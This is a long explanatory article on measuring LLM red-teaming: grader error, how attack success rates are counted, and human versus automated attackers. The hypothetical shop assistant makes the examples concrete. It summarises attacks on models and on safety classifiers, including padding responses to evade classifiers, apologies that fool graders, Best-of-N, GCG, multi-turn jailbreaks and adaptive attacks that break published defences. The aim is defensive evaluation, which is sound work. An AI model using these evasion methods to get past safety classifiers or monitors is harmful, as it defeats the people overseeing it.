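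The formula doesn't work if sensitivity and specificity add to 1. The grader would then flag real successes and harmless responses equally often, so its flags would contain no information and the formula would divide by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case. Near that point, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator. The shop's grader has a denominator of 0.8. A grader with 55% sensitivity and 55% specificity has a denominator of 0.1, so its variance would be 64 times as large, other things equal.

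Even with a good grader, a small error in the estimated specificity can greatly change the calculated true rate when successful attacks are rare. If the shop had estimated the specificity at 96% instead of 95%, the formula would have given a true rate of 3.2%. An estimate of 94% would have given 0.8%, and 93% would have given a negative rate, which is impossible. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, the shop would need people to label about 1,800 harmless responses.

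In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic grader's results put two sets of responses 11.3 percentage points apart. Correcting those results with 48 labelled responses per set reduced the gap to 3.2 points. With so few labels, the interval around that figure ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so the data couldn't show which set had the higher rate.

Using the same grader error rates for two models can bias a comparison between them, severely if the grader is weak (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). The error rates might differ because, for example, one model words its refusals in a way that the grader recognises more easily.

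The formula can't correct the result when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for agents that handle transactions in commercial use, describes one dataset in which the grader reported no defects. It concludes that such a result can't limit the range of possible true rates without independent human labels. For graders that do flag defects, the study estimates that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, if there are no false alarms.

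The study overgeneralizes when it treats every nonzero rate from an insensitive grader as an undercount, because false positives can push the reported rate above the true one. On the shop's run, where the true success rate is 2%, a grader that catches only 20% of successes but also flags 5% of harmless responses would report a rate of 5.3%.

### What researchers measured

An early comparison of red-teaming suites found large grading errors. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on four models. They used about 5,000 attack prompts from the suites and labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand. In the worst case, garak had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT and Giskard, which used language models as graders, were more reliable than the other two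 suites, which relied mainly on matching words or patterns. The study tested 2024 versions of the suites, and garak has since added language-model detectors, so the ranking may be out of date.

Graders trained for safety work can do much better on ordinary responses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-source safety classifiers on the same 100 responses, half of which at least two of three people had labelled harmful. It also tested them on versions that a language model had rewritten in other styles, including as stories. A separate test attacked the classifiers by adding harmless text before and after each response. The table converts the classifiers' error rates to sensitivity and specificity.

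| Classifier | Specificity, original responses | Sensitivity, original responses | Sensitivity, rewritten as stories | Sensitivity, harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 78% | 88% | 64% | 88% |
| ShieldGemma | 90% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| WildGuard | 88% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

With only 50 harmful responses, each one counts for two percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little, but the large drops are harder to dismiss. WildGuard was the best classifier on the original responses, yet it missed every harmful response after the researchers added the text. The HarmBench classifier withstood that attack, but its sensitivity fell from 88% to 6% when the researchers appended a very long harmless passage. When the responses were rewritten as stories, every new human label matched the original.

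An attacker using this method in practice would have to control the target or get it to write the extra text. Eiras and colleagues think getting the target to write it is probably feasible for some models, but they added the text themselves. Even without such an attack, most of WildGuard's flags could be wrong despite its 93% accuracy. If it had the same error rates on the shop's 1,000 attacks, it would flag about 137 responses, of which only about 20 would be real successes.

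The more recent results conflict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two human-labelled sets of 400 and 330 responses, using the same general-purpose language model for the five graders that need one. The best grader, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. JailbreakBench's grader agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. Only 73 of the 330 attacks in that set had succeeded, so a grader that marked every attack as failed would have agreed with the human labels on 78%.

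*A Coin Flip for Safety* found much lower accuracy. Its researchers attacked four open-weight models and collected 6,642 human labels. On a balanced selection of 2,746 responses, four graders did only slightly better than chance on average. Two of the four, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, were 92% and 83% accurate in the tests by Eiras and colleagues.

The choice of responses probably explains much of this difference. People labelled only responses that a version of StrongReject had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any grader can recognise. The study therefore can't show how many successful attacks StrongReject missed. Its coin-flip result applies to flagged responses, which a report presents as successful attacks, and not to a whole test run. By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or about 22%,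 although the percentages printed next to the counts appear to be reversed.

False alarms also inflate the measured success of some attacks more than others. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, can try up to 10,000 variations of a request, and the grader may raise a false alarm on any of the responses. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful.

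The choice of grader can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that a rule-based grader marked as successful 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT grader put the rates at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, making Haiku look more vulnerable.

### Why graders make mistakes

Some responses contain both a refusal and content the model should have withheld. The shop's assistant might write, "I'm sorry, I can't share other customers' details, but that parcel is going to 14 Mill Lane." In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the target refused and then gave a harmful answer. PyRIT's grader detected the harmful information but still passed the response because it treated any refusal as a failed attack.

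Apologies can have a similar effect. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apologetic refusal to the start of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked 11 language models which version was safer. The correct answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology. In a more realistic test, with responses from two different models, an apology changed the overall preference by at most 15 percentage points. Changing the order of the responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points. All the graders were 2024 models or older. Newer ones may be harder to mislead, and a shop can easily check this by adding apologies to a few responses known to be failures.

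Like garak's two language-model detectors, other graders differ in how they treat responses that comply but give the attacker nothing useful. JailbreakRadar's grader can count incomplete or fictional content as progress towards the attacker's goal, and it was among the less accurate graders in Mu's comparison. JADES checks how much of the requested information the response contains, which may explain why it wrongly flagged only 5.8% of the failed attacks in one dataset and 3.9% in the other.

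Sometimes the grader has missing or incorrect information about the application. Giskard generates its own requirements for a target, and in another of Brokman and colleagues' examples, it required a way for users to report problems. The target correctly refused to help someone hack a school's computers, but the grader failed it for not offering a way to report problems.

Supplying the right information doesn't always help either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with altered safety policies. Under one, any mention of sexual content was unsafe and any mention of self-harm was safe. On the multilingual test set, the graders needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5% on average. They were also about as accurate with no policy as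 with the researchers' ordinary one, so they were probably relying on what they had learned in training.

This is a warning for any company that writes its own rubric, but it may matter less for the shop's refund rule. Most of the graders correctly followed an absurd policy that classed only ball sports as unsafe, presumably because it didn't conflict with anything they had learned. A refund limit doesn't conflict with a general idea of safety either. The shop might have more trouble with a rule that treats a harmless-looking fact, such as a delivery date, as confidential.

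Unfamiliar words can also mislead graders. Alloula and colleagues wrote English test prompts with slang or references from after July 2024, around the time the graders' training data ended. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised average performance by about 10%. Similar explanations of regional terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts did not consistently help, probably because the graders already knew most of the terms. These are all major languages, so the result may not hold for smaller ones.

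Government AI safety institutes and related offices from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, jointly tested graders across languages. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), describes language-model graders as promising as a baseline but recommends that people still check the results, especially for subtle harms.

Finally, a grader may make the same mistakes as the target. If the assistant pays a second refund because a customer's story sounds reasonable, a grader built on the same model may accept the story too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders share errors with one another. On responses that every other grader had marked wrongly, the remaining grader's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. This is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't show how much worse a grader does when it comes from the same model family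 as the target.

### Reducing the errors

State checks avoid most of these problems when a failure leaves a record, because an apology or an unfamiliar language doesn't change the ledger. The studies above tested graders on text, so they give no error rate for state checks. For refund abuse, the shop can also use the ledger in place of human labels to calculate its text grader's sensitivity and specificity on all 1,000 attacks.

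Combining several graders by majority vote can cancel out opposite biases, but it can't correct errors that most of them share. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three language models this way, choosing them partly because they had opposite biases. The panel was less sensitive to misleading features than individual graders usually were, though apologies and the order of responses still affected it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that panels aren't enough, since graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

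In the live-traffic example, suppose the company sends all 10,890 flagged messages to a second evaluator with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If the two evaluators make their mistakes independently, 1,809 flags remain, of which 810, or about 45%, are correct. The second evaluator also wrongly clears 90 messages that the first had correctly flagged. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, the company pays for another round of checks that removes almost none of the false flags.

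*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise on testing agents, in which the safety institutes used two grader models and had people check both. Because graders can make the same mistakes, people should check some of the verdicts on which the graders agree, as well as the disagreements.

Automated graders seem to work better with a rubric of specific factual questions than with a request for one overall verdict. The two most accurate graders in Mu's comparison, JADES and StrongReject, both divide the decision into parts. JADES came first on both datasets, including the one its developers didn't build. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both datasets are in English and JailbreakRadar, which also divides its decision into criteria, did worse.

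Alloula and colleagues found another improvement that takes little effort. When they asked graders to sort prompts into categories 1 and 2 under the same rules, without mentioning safety, the graders followed the changed policies more than twice as well. The shop could rewrite its refund criterion in the same way, with excessive refunds as category 1 and everything else as category 2. They also caution that a grader that follows new information more readily is easier to mislead with false information. This matters if the grader reads delivery notes that an attacker may have written.

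Measuring how well automated grading works still requires human review, which is expensive. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports that a reference label cost about 16 times as much as a grader's score, so the shop should choose carefully which responses its employees read. If they read all 66 flagged responses, they will find the 17 successful attacks. Finding the three that the grader missed is harder, because they are among 934 passes, and a random sample of 100 passes has only about a 29% chance of including even one. The shop can estimate the grader's sensitivity more cheaply by adding known failures to the conversations it grades, as long as they resemble what attackers really achieve.

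A company that operates in several languages needs a separate sample for each. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes this in its checklist, along with recording reviewers' language skills and allowing for disagreement among them. At least two people should label some of the same responses, so the company can see how often its reviewers disagree before attributing errors to the grader.

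To compare two models or two versions of an application, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* recommends a paired audit over the correction formula where feasible. The shop's reviewers would judge both versions' responses to the same attacks and compare their verdicts directly. The shop should also run the grader more than once. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when it judged the same responses again, even with its randomness setting at zero.

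## What does an attack success rate tell you?

Even if every verdict in the shop's report were correct, the shop couldn't infer from "Refund abuse: 6 of 40 goals reached" how likely its assistant is to pay an improper refund. The result also depends on what the suite counted, how often it tried and where its attacks came from.

### Attempts, conversations and goals

Suppose the suite ran five conversations for each of the 40 goals, with four attacking messages in each conversation. The assistant paid one improper refund in each of 12 conversations out of the 200, and those 12 covered six goals. These results give three success rates.

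| Rate | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | How often one attacking message succeeds | 12 of 800 | 1.5% |
| Per conversation | How often one whole exchange succeeds | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Per goal | How many goals the attacker reaches at least once within the attempt budget | 6 of 40 | 15% |

The rate per conversation is the closest estimate of how often a dishonest customer would succeed in one visit. The rate per goal shows what share of the listed tricks would work for someone willing to send 20 messages.

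A public contest in spring 2025 produced a much wider gap. Participants attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The average success rate was 12.7% per user session. It was 100% per targeted behaviour, because participants got every model to commit every kind of violation.

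The choice of unit can also change which model looks safest. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study by the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the same models ranked differently on single messages than on whole conversations.

The rate also depends on whether the suite stops testing a goal after it succeeds. Suppose three of the shop's six goals first succeeded in the first conversation and the others in the third, fourth and fifth. If the suite had moved on after each success, it would have recorded six successes in 185 conversations, a rate of 3.2% per conversation instead of 6%. The assistant would have behaved the same way, but the suite would have tried the easiest goals fewer times.

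Some researchers count an attack as successful only if it succeeds repeatedly. If an attack succeeds half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 99.9%, while the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack only if all ten checks agreed, which lowered the rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. In their tests, however, the drop came from the grader's inconsistency and disappeared when they removed the grader's randomness.

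### What repetition adds

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

But a 1% average can also hide very different applications. The table shows three, each tested on 100 goals.

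| Chance of success per attempt | Goals reached after 1 attempt each | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% for ten goals, zero for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% for one goal, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, repetition adds nothing, and the shop can solve its problem by repairing one fault. The first row has no single fault to repair, so limiting how often a customer can try might help more. For a given average and independent attempts, equal chances across goals are the worst case, because the attacker then repeats the fewest successes on goals already reached. The formula therefore gives a ceiling if the shop knows only the average.

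Published results fall below that ceiling. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some goals were much harder than others, or because later attempts tended to fail in the same way as earlier ones.

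This also makes it risky to convert a success rate over K attempts into a rate for one. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives the formula p ≈ 1 − (1 − rate)^(1/K) and cautions that it assumes independent, identical attempts. The three Opus 4.5 results come from the same model and test, but the formula converts them to 4.7%, 4.0% and 1.0% per attempt.

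A better forecast has to account for how the chance of success differs between goals. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat each goal's chance as a draw from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of goals still unachieved after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many goals have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.5, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 cuts that share to about a tenth of its earlier value.

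Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that, of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the higher success rate at one attempt had the lower rate by 15 attempts. Their forecast works only if the curve fits the data. A single beta curve couldn't fit the results in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), where attacks succeeded on nearly every try for some goals and never succeeded in 100 tries for many others.

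### What a clean run shows

The true success rate can be above zero even when no attack in a run succeeds. If a kind of attack worked 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make such a run even less likely, so 1% is roughly the upper 95% confidence bound on the success rate. For n attempts with no successes, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

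At a 1% success rate, 1,000 attacks could still lead to ten improper refunds. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 separate tests with no successful attack. If the suite sends 30 messages ten times each and the assistant always responds to a given message in the same way, the shop has tested only 30 attacks, and the bound is about 9.5%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, up to 2.3% of similar ones could be vulnerable. In a more general test, single attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, according to Anthropic's figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). A model with that failure rate would pass 129 independent single-attempt tests in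 a row about 77% of the time. The browser result is good news, but it doesn't show that browser-based prompt injection is solved.

The same model can show no failures when a test samples one response per request and many when it samples more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2, an older model, 50 harmful requests without disguising them. With one response per request, a language-model grader found no successful attacks. With 100 responses per request, the same grader found at least one successful attack for 25 of the 50 requests.

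These results are consistent with each other. Fifty tests without a successful attack are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8% per attempt. If every attempt had the same 0.7% chance of success, attacks would succeed on about half the requests within 100 tries. The true number of successful requests may be lower than 25, because checking 100 responses per request also creates more chances for a false alarm.

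All of these bounds hold only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. An adaptive attacker can start with something that worked on another shop, read the assistant's replies, abandon weak ideas and repeat what works, rather than pick attacks at random from the suite's list. If one goal in 100 always succeeds and the rest always fail, a random sample of attacks will put the success rate at about 1%, but a customer who has found that goal will succeed every time and can tell other customers.

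The 2025 contest's organisers collected strong attacks from it and ran them against 19 models, most of which had been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, whereas only 3.4% of attempts had succeeded during the contest. The contest figure includes participants' failed first ideas, while the later results mostly reflect what participants had learned from those failures.

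A test run in which no attack succeeds is stronger evidence if the suite's attacker adapts than if it uses stored prompts. Even then, the result puts no upper limit on how often a more skilful attacker could succeed. In a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic has reported results from a fixed set of attacks separately from results with adaptive attackers. A company testing its own application could easily do the same.

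### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and other researchers at Microsoft, argues that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. A measured rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals, the definition of success and the conditions of the attack. A fair comparison requires two probabilities that are worth comparing and tests that measure both accurately. For example, comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another would fail the first requirement, however many patients took part.

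The paper's main example is a study that reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings under which a model writes its answers, and 31% for GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request. But Generation Exploitation got 392 responses to each request and succeeded if the highest-scoring one was harmful, while GCG got only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so we can't tell from the two figures which attack is better.

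Chouldechova and her co-authors then repeated part of that study on two Llama 2 models. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under most settings. With 49 responses per request, it rose as they made the models' output more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave others a small chance where they had almost none before. This barely changed the average chance of success per response, but it made repeated attempts much more effective.

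In another test, they sent 160 unaltered requests to the smaller model 50 times each, again with very random output, and reached an attack success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different grader. A sophisticated attack that gets 50 tries should therefore have to outperform sending the unaltered request 50 times.

The argument has limits, as its authors acknowledge, because red-teaming can also be used to prove that a failure exists. If the assistant refunds 180 euros for a 95-euro kettle, the shop has found a fault, whether the suite needed one attempt or 392.

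Nguyen and colleagues' results support the general point, but less clearly than the headline suggests. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded more often than one that wraps it in fiction, by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack was allowed 25 responses per request and the fictional one a single response. When both were allowed at most five, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points below the fictional one's. The researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so they can't tell how much of the reversal came from the number of responses.

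Two published single-attempt attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 differ by more than a factor of nine. The rate was 4.7% on Gray Swan's benchmark and 0.5% in a later public contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026).

The most likely reason is the choice of attacks. The Decoder describes those in the benchmark as "very strong", whereas the contest figure includes every attempt that participants submitted. The scenarios also differed, and the published figures don't show how much each difference contributed. As the Microsoft researchers would expect, the two figures can both be right because they measure different things. Still, Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals on the benchmark, and its attack success rate in the contest was far below the 3.2% average for all 272,000 attempts. A rough judgement that one model resists attacks better than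 most may therefore hold across tests, even if the percentages differ.

An attack success rate can also mislead if the test includes requests that the model is allowed to answer. An earlier study reported success above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and her co-authors compared the ten requests with OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted refunds allowed by its own rules as successful attacks.

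Rates for different risks are hard to compare, even within one report. The shop's assistant obeyed 3 of 200 planted delivery notes and failed on 6 of 40 refund goals. The second rate is ten times the first, but the notes may have been easier to resist, so the assistant isn't necessarily ten times better at handling injection than refund abuse. Readers will be tempted to make this comparison when a report is organised by OWASP category.

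Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities*, a page of its product documentation, cautions anyone comparing results from different tools that the attack success rate depends heavily on the attempt budget, the prompts and the grader. Promptfoo's longer article estimates that such choices can change the rate by 50 percentage points or more. But that article uses the term inconsistently, first defining the success rate as a share of attempts and then giving examples that count a target as broken if any attempt works.

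If two suppliers send the shop attack success rates of 2% and 15% for rival assistants, the shop should therefore ask to test both with the same attack goals, budget and access. Comparing two versions of its own assistant is easier because the shop controls all these conditions.

### A fixed set of tests and the wider class

Even a fair comparison on one set of tests may not hold for other tests of the same kind. In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., AI 800-3), which addresses this problem for ordinary benchmarks, where a model answers questions correctly or incorrectly. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

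Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can be nearly equal but have very different uncertainty. The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy is that the model may answer the same questions differently next time. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be in the set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's announcement, *New Report*.

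Suppose six of the shop's 40 refund goals always succeeded and the other 34 never did. Every new run on those goals would give a success rate of exactly 15%. But if the 40 goals were a random sample of all the refund tricks customers might try, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate across all those tricks would run from about 7% to 29%. The shop could narrow that interval only by adding new goals, not by repeating each attack 1,000 times.

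Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models for such estimates. In a simple version, the model's ability and the question's difficulty together determine the chance p of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The method estimates an ability for each language model and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions fit the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower intervals.

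It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of puzzles, one about tables of data and one about logical arguments. On the table puzzles, they were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. The three applications with a 1% average differ in the same way.

Several of these ideas apply to red-teaming. The shop can state whether its attack success rate describes 40 particular goals or a wider class, and it can treat new goals and repeated attempts as different kinds of evidence. A mixed model could also help the shop compare several versions of the assistant on the same goals.

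Sampling is the main part that doesn't carry over. A benchmark's designers can at least try to describe the class of questions they want to represent, but nobody has a list of all possible attacks. Attackers also look for the weakest point, not a typical one. An adaptive attacker's messages depend on earlier replies, so the shop would have to analyse whole conversations, not separate messages. Mixed models also usually assume that difficulty varies smoothly, which may fit badly if some attacks nearly always work and others never do. A "generalized" attack rate would at best describe more attacks like those in the suite.

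### The least a report must state

An attack success rate needs enough context for readers to work out what would happen under other conditions, or to see that they can't. The table lists the minimum context, with example entries for the shop's refund tests.

| What to state | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Application and settings | Version 12, with the refund tool and payment code active, tested on 1 October |
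| Attacker | A logged-in customer who can write in the chat but can't see the assistant's instructions, played by a model that reads each reply |
| Goals and definition of success | 40 goals that two employees wrote from the refund rules; success means that the ledger shows more refunded than the customer paid |
| Attempt budget and stopping rule | Five conversations per goal, four messages each, no early stopping, order data reset after every conversation |
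| Counts behind the rate | 6 of 40 goals, 12 of 200 conversations, 12 of 800 messages |
| Spread between goals | One goal succeeded in all five conversations, two in two, three in one |
| Result without an attack | No overpayment in 40 ordinary refund requests |
| Grader | A ledger check, which employees confirmed by hand for all 12 successes and 50 failures |
| Scope | These 40 goals only, since the employees didn't draw them at random from a wider class |

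The first entry matters because the same model can perform very differently in different applications. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The largest developers don't report prompt injection results consistently. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for several different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

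Promptfoo suggests nine questions to ask about a success rate, and most of the answers are in the table. It also recommends reporting the median and 95th percentile of the number of attempts before a success, and the cost per success. Cost would be useful for the shop, because few customers are likely to try an attack that takes 50 euros' worth of messages to get a 5-euro refund.

If a supplier can't provide the counts or the attempt budget, Promptfoo advises treating the rate as "directional, not comparable". Even the direction may be unreliable, since a rate can rise only because the new run allowed more attempts. The shop can still ask for the conversations in which the attacks succeeded and fix the weaknesses they reveal.

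## Do automated tools or human red teams find more failures?

Published comparisons disagree. In a 2024 study of chat models, professional red-teamers did far better than automated attacks. On a public challenge platform, users who wrote attack scripts did better than users who typed every message. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its own attacker model had easily beaten the participants in a human contest. Part of this change is due to language models becoming much better attackers. But people and programs also differed in how many tries they had, what they knew about the target and how long their conversations were, so none of these studies isolates what people contribute.

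### How much did conversation length matter?

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human red-teamers with six automated attacks on four hardened versions of Meta's Llama 3. Scale AI supplied the red-teamers, most of whom had already tested at least three advanced models before those models were released. They tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat window. If the first person got only a partial answer, a second person started again. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another person also started again.

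The table shows the attack success rates. The third column counts a request if at least one of the six automated attacks succeeded.

| Defence | People | Any automated attack | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

CYGNET wasn't open source, so Li and colleagues took the 0% success rates for automated attacks on it from its developers' own tests, and they warn against comparing those figures directly with the human success rate. On the other three defences, the human success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of all the automated attacks combined.

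The grading was slightly stricter for human attacks. A human attack counted only if its author, a reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it successful, while an automated attack needed only GPT-4o and one reviewer. Other conditions favoured people. They could continue a conversation and change how random the model's replies were, and up to three people worked on each request. The automated attacks used a single message and default settings. Two of the automated methods could use the model's internal calculations, which people couldn't see, but that didn't make up for the other differences.

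About 92% of the successful human attacks used more than one message. We can't tell how many needed to, because someone with 30 minutes and an open chat has no reason to fit everything into one message. To separate the effect of longer conversations from the effect of having a human attacker, researchers would have to limit people to one message or let programs hold conversations. Li and colleagues suggested both experiments for later work. They had left out Crescendo, the gradual attack that PyRIT now includes, because its code wasn't public yet.

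*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested whether four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could get nine chat models to comply with 70 harmful requests. After an initial instruction, the attackers planned and carried out the conversations without human help. The reported success rate of 97.14% equals 68 out of 70, so it may count a request as a success if any of the 36 combinations of attacker and target succeeded. That would be a far easier standard than a separate rate for each target. The experiment shows that persuading a model over several messages no longer requires a person, but its success rate can't be compared with the 2024 figures because it had no human attackers and used different targets.

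Feedback also helps both human and automated attackers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on its attacker model, reports that an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it sent attacks one after another and learned from the target's responses than when it sent the same number of independent attacks. The difference was largest when the attacker had many queries. People in a chat get this feedback automatically. Much of their lead in 2024 therefore probably came from advantages that attack programs have since acquired, though that share can't be calculated from the study's results.

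### Did scripts win, or did persistent users?

Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free platform where users try to make protected language models reveal secrets or break their rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the company's researchers, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges. When users used automation on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they did not.

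"Automation" here means that a person wrote or adapted a script. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the same user also worked on the challenge by hand. The study therefore compares people who had scripts with people who didn't, and it can't show how a red-teaming suite would do on its own. Purely automated cases succeeded more often (76.9%) than mixed ones (63.1%), but the mixed group probably contains more of the difficult cases, because users who fail with one method are more likely to try the other.

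Automated sessions also involved far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. Mulla and colleagues used volume to sort the sessions, starting with the rule that ten or fewer requests meant manual work and more than 1,000 meant automation. Someone who sent three messages with little effort and left would count as a manual failure. Such users may have been common, since 41% of users never solved a challenge.

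Users chose their own method, and those who wrote scripts were probably more skilled and more motivated to win, which could also explain the gap. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because users have more reason to automate a challenge that they can't solve by hand.

The choice of challenge explains almost none of the 22-point gap, according to a rough calculation from the study's results for each challenge. If the manual users had faced the same mix of challenges as the automated users and kept their own success rate on each, they would still have succeeded in about 48% of cases. Automation was also ahead on 25 of the 30 challenges, though only a handful of people used it on some of them. The remaining possible explanations are the scripts themselves, the extra attempts and the users' skill.

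Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes to reach a solution, compared with 11.6 minutes for successful automated users. Mulla and colleagues attribute this partly to a selection effect, since people don't write scripts for problems they can solve in two minutes. They conclude that automation suits systematic searches and people suit creative tasks. Their timings don't fully support this, because manual users were also faster on the challenges the study classes as systematic exploration.

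The result is a good reason for a company like the shop to give its human testers a scripting tool, but it is much weaker evidence for buying a suite instead of employing testers.

### Many people against one program

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed list of attacks or a general attack program not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

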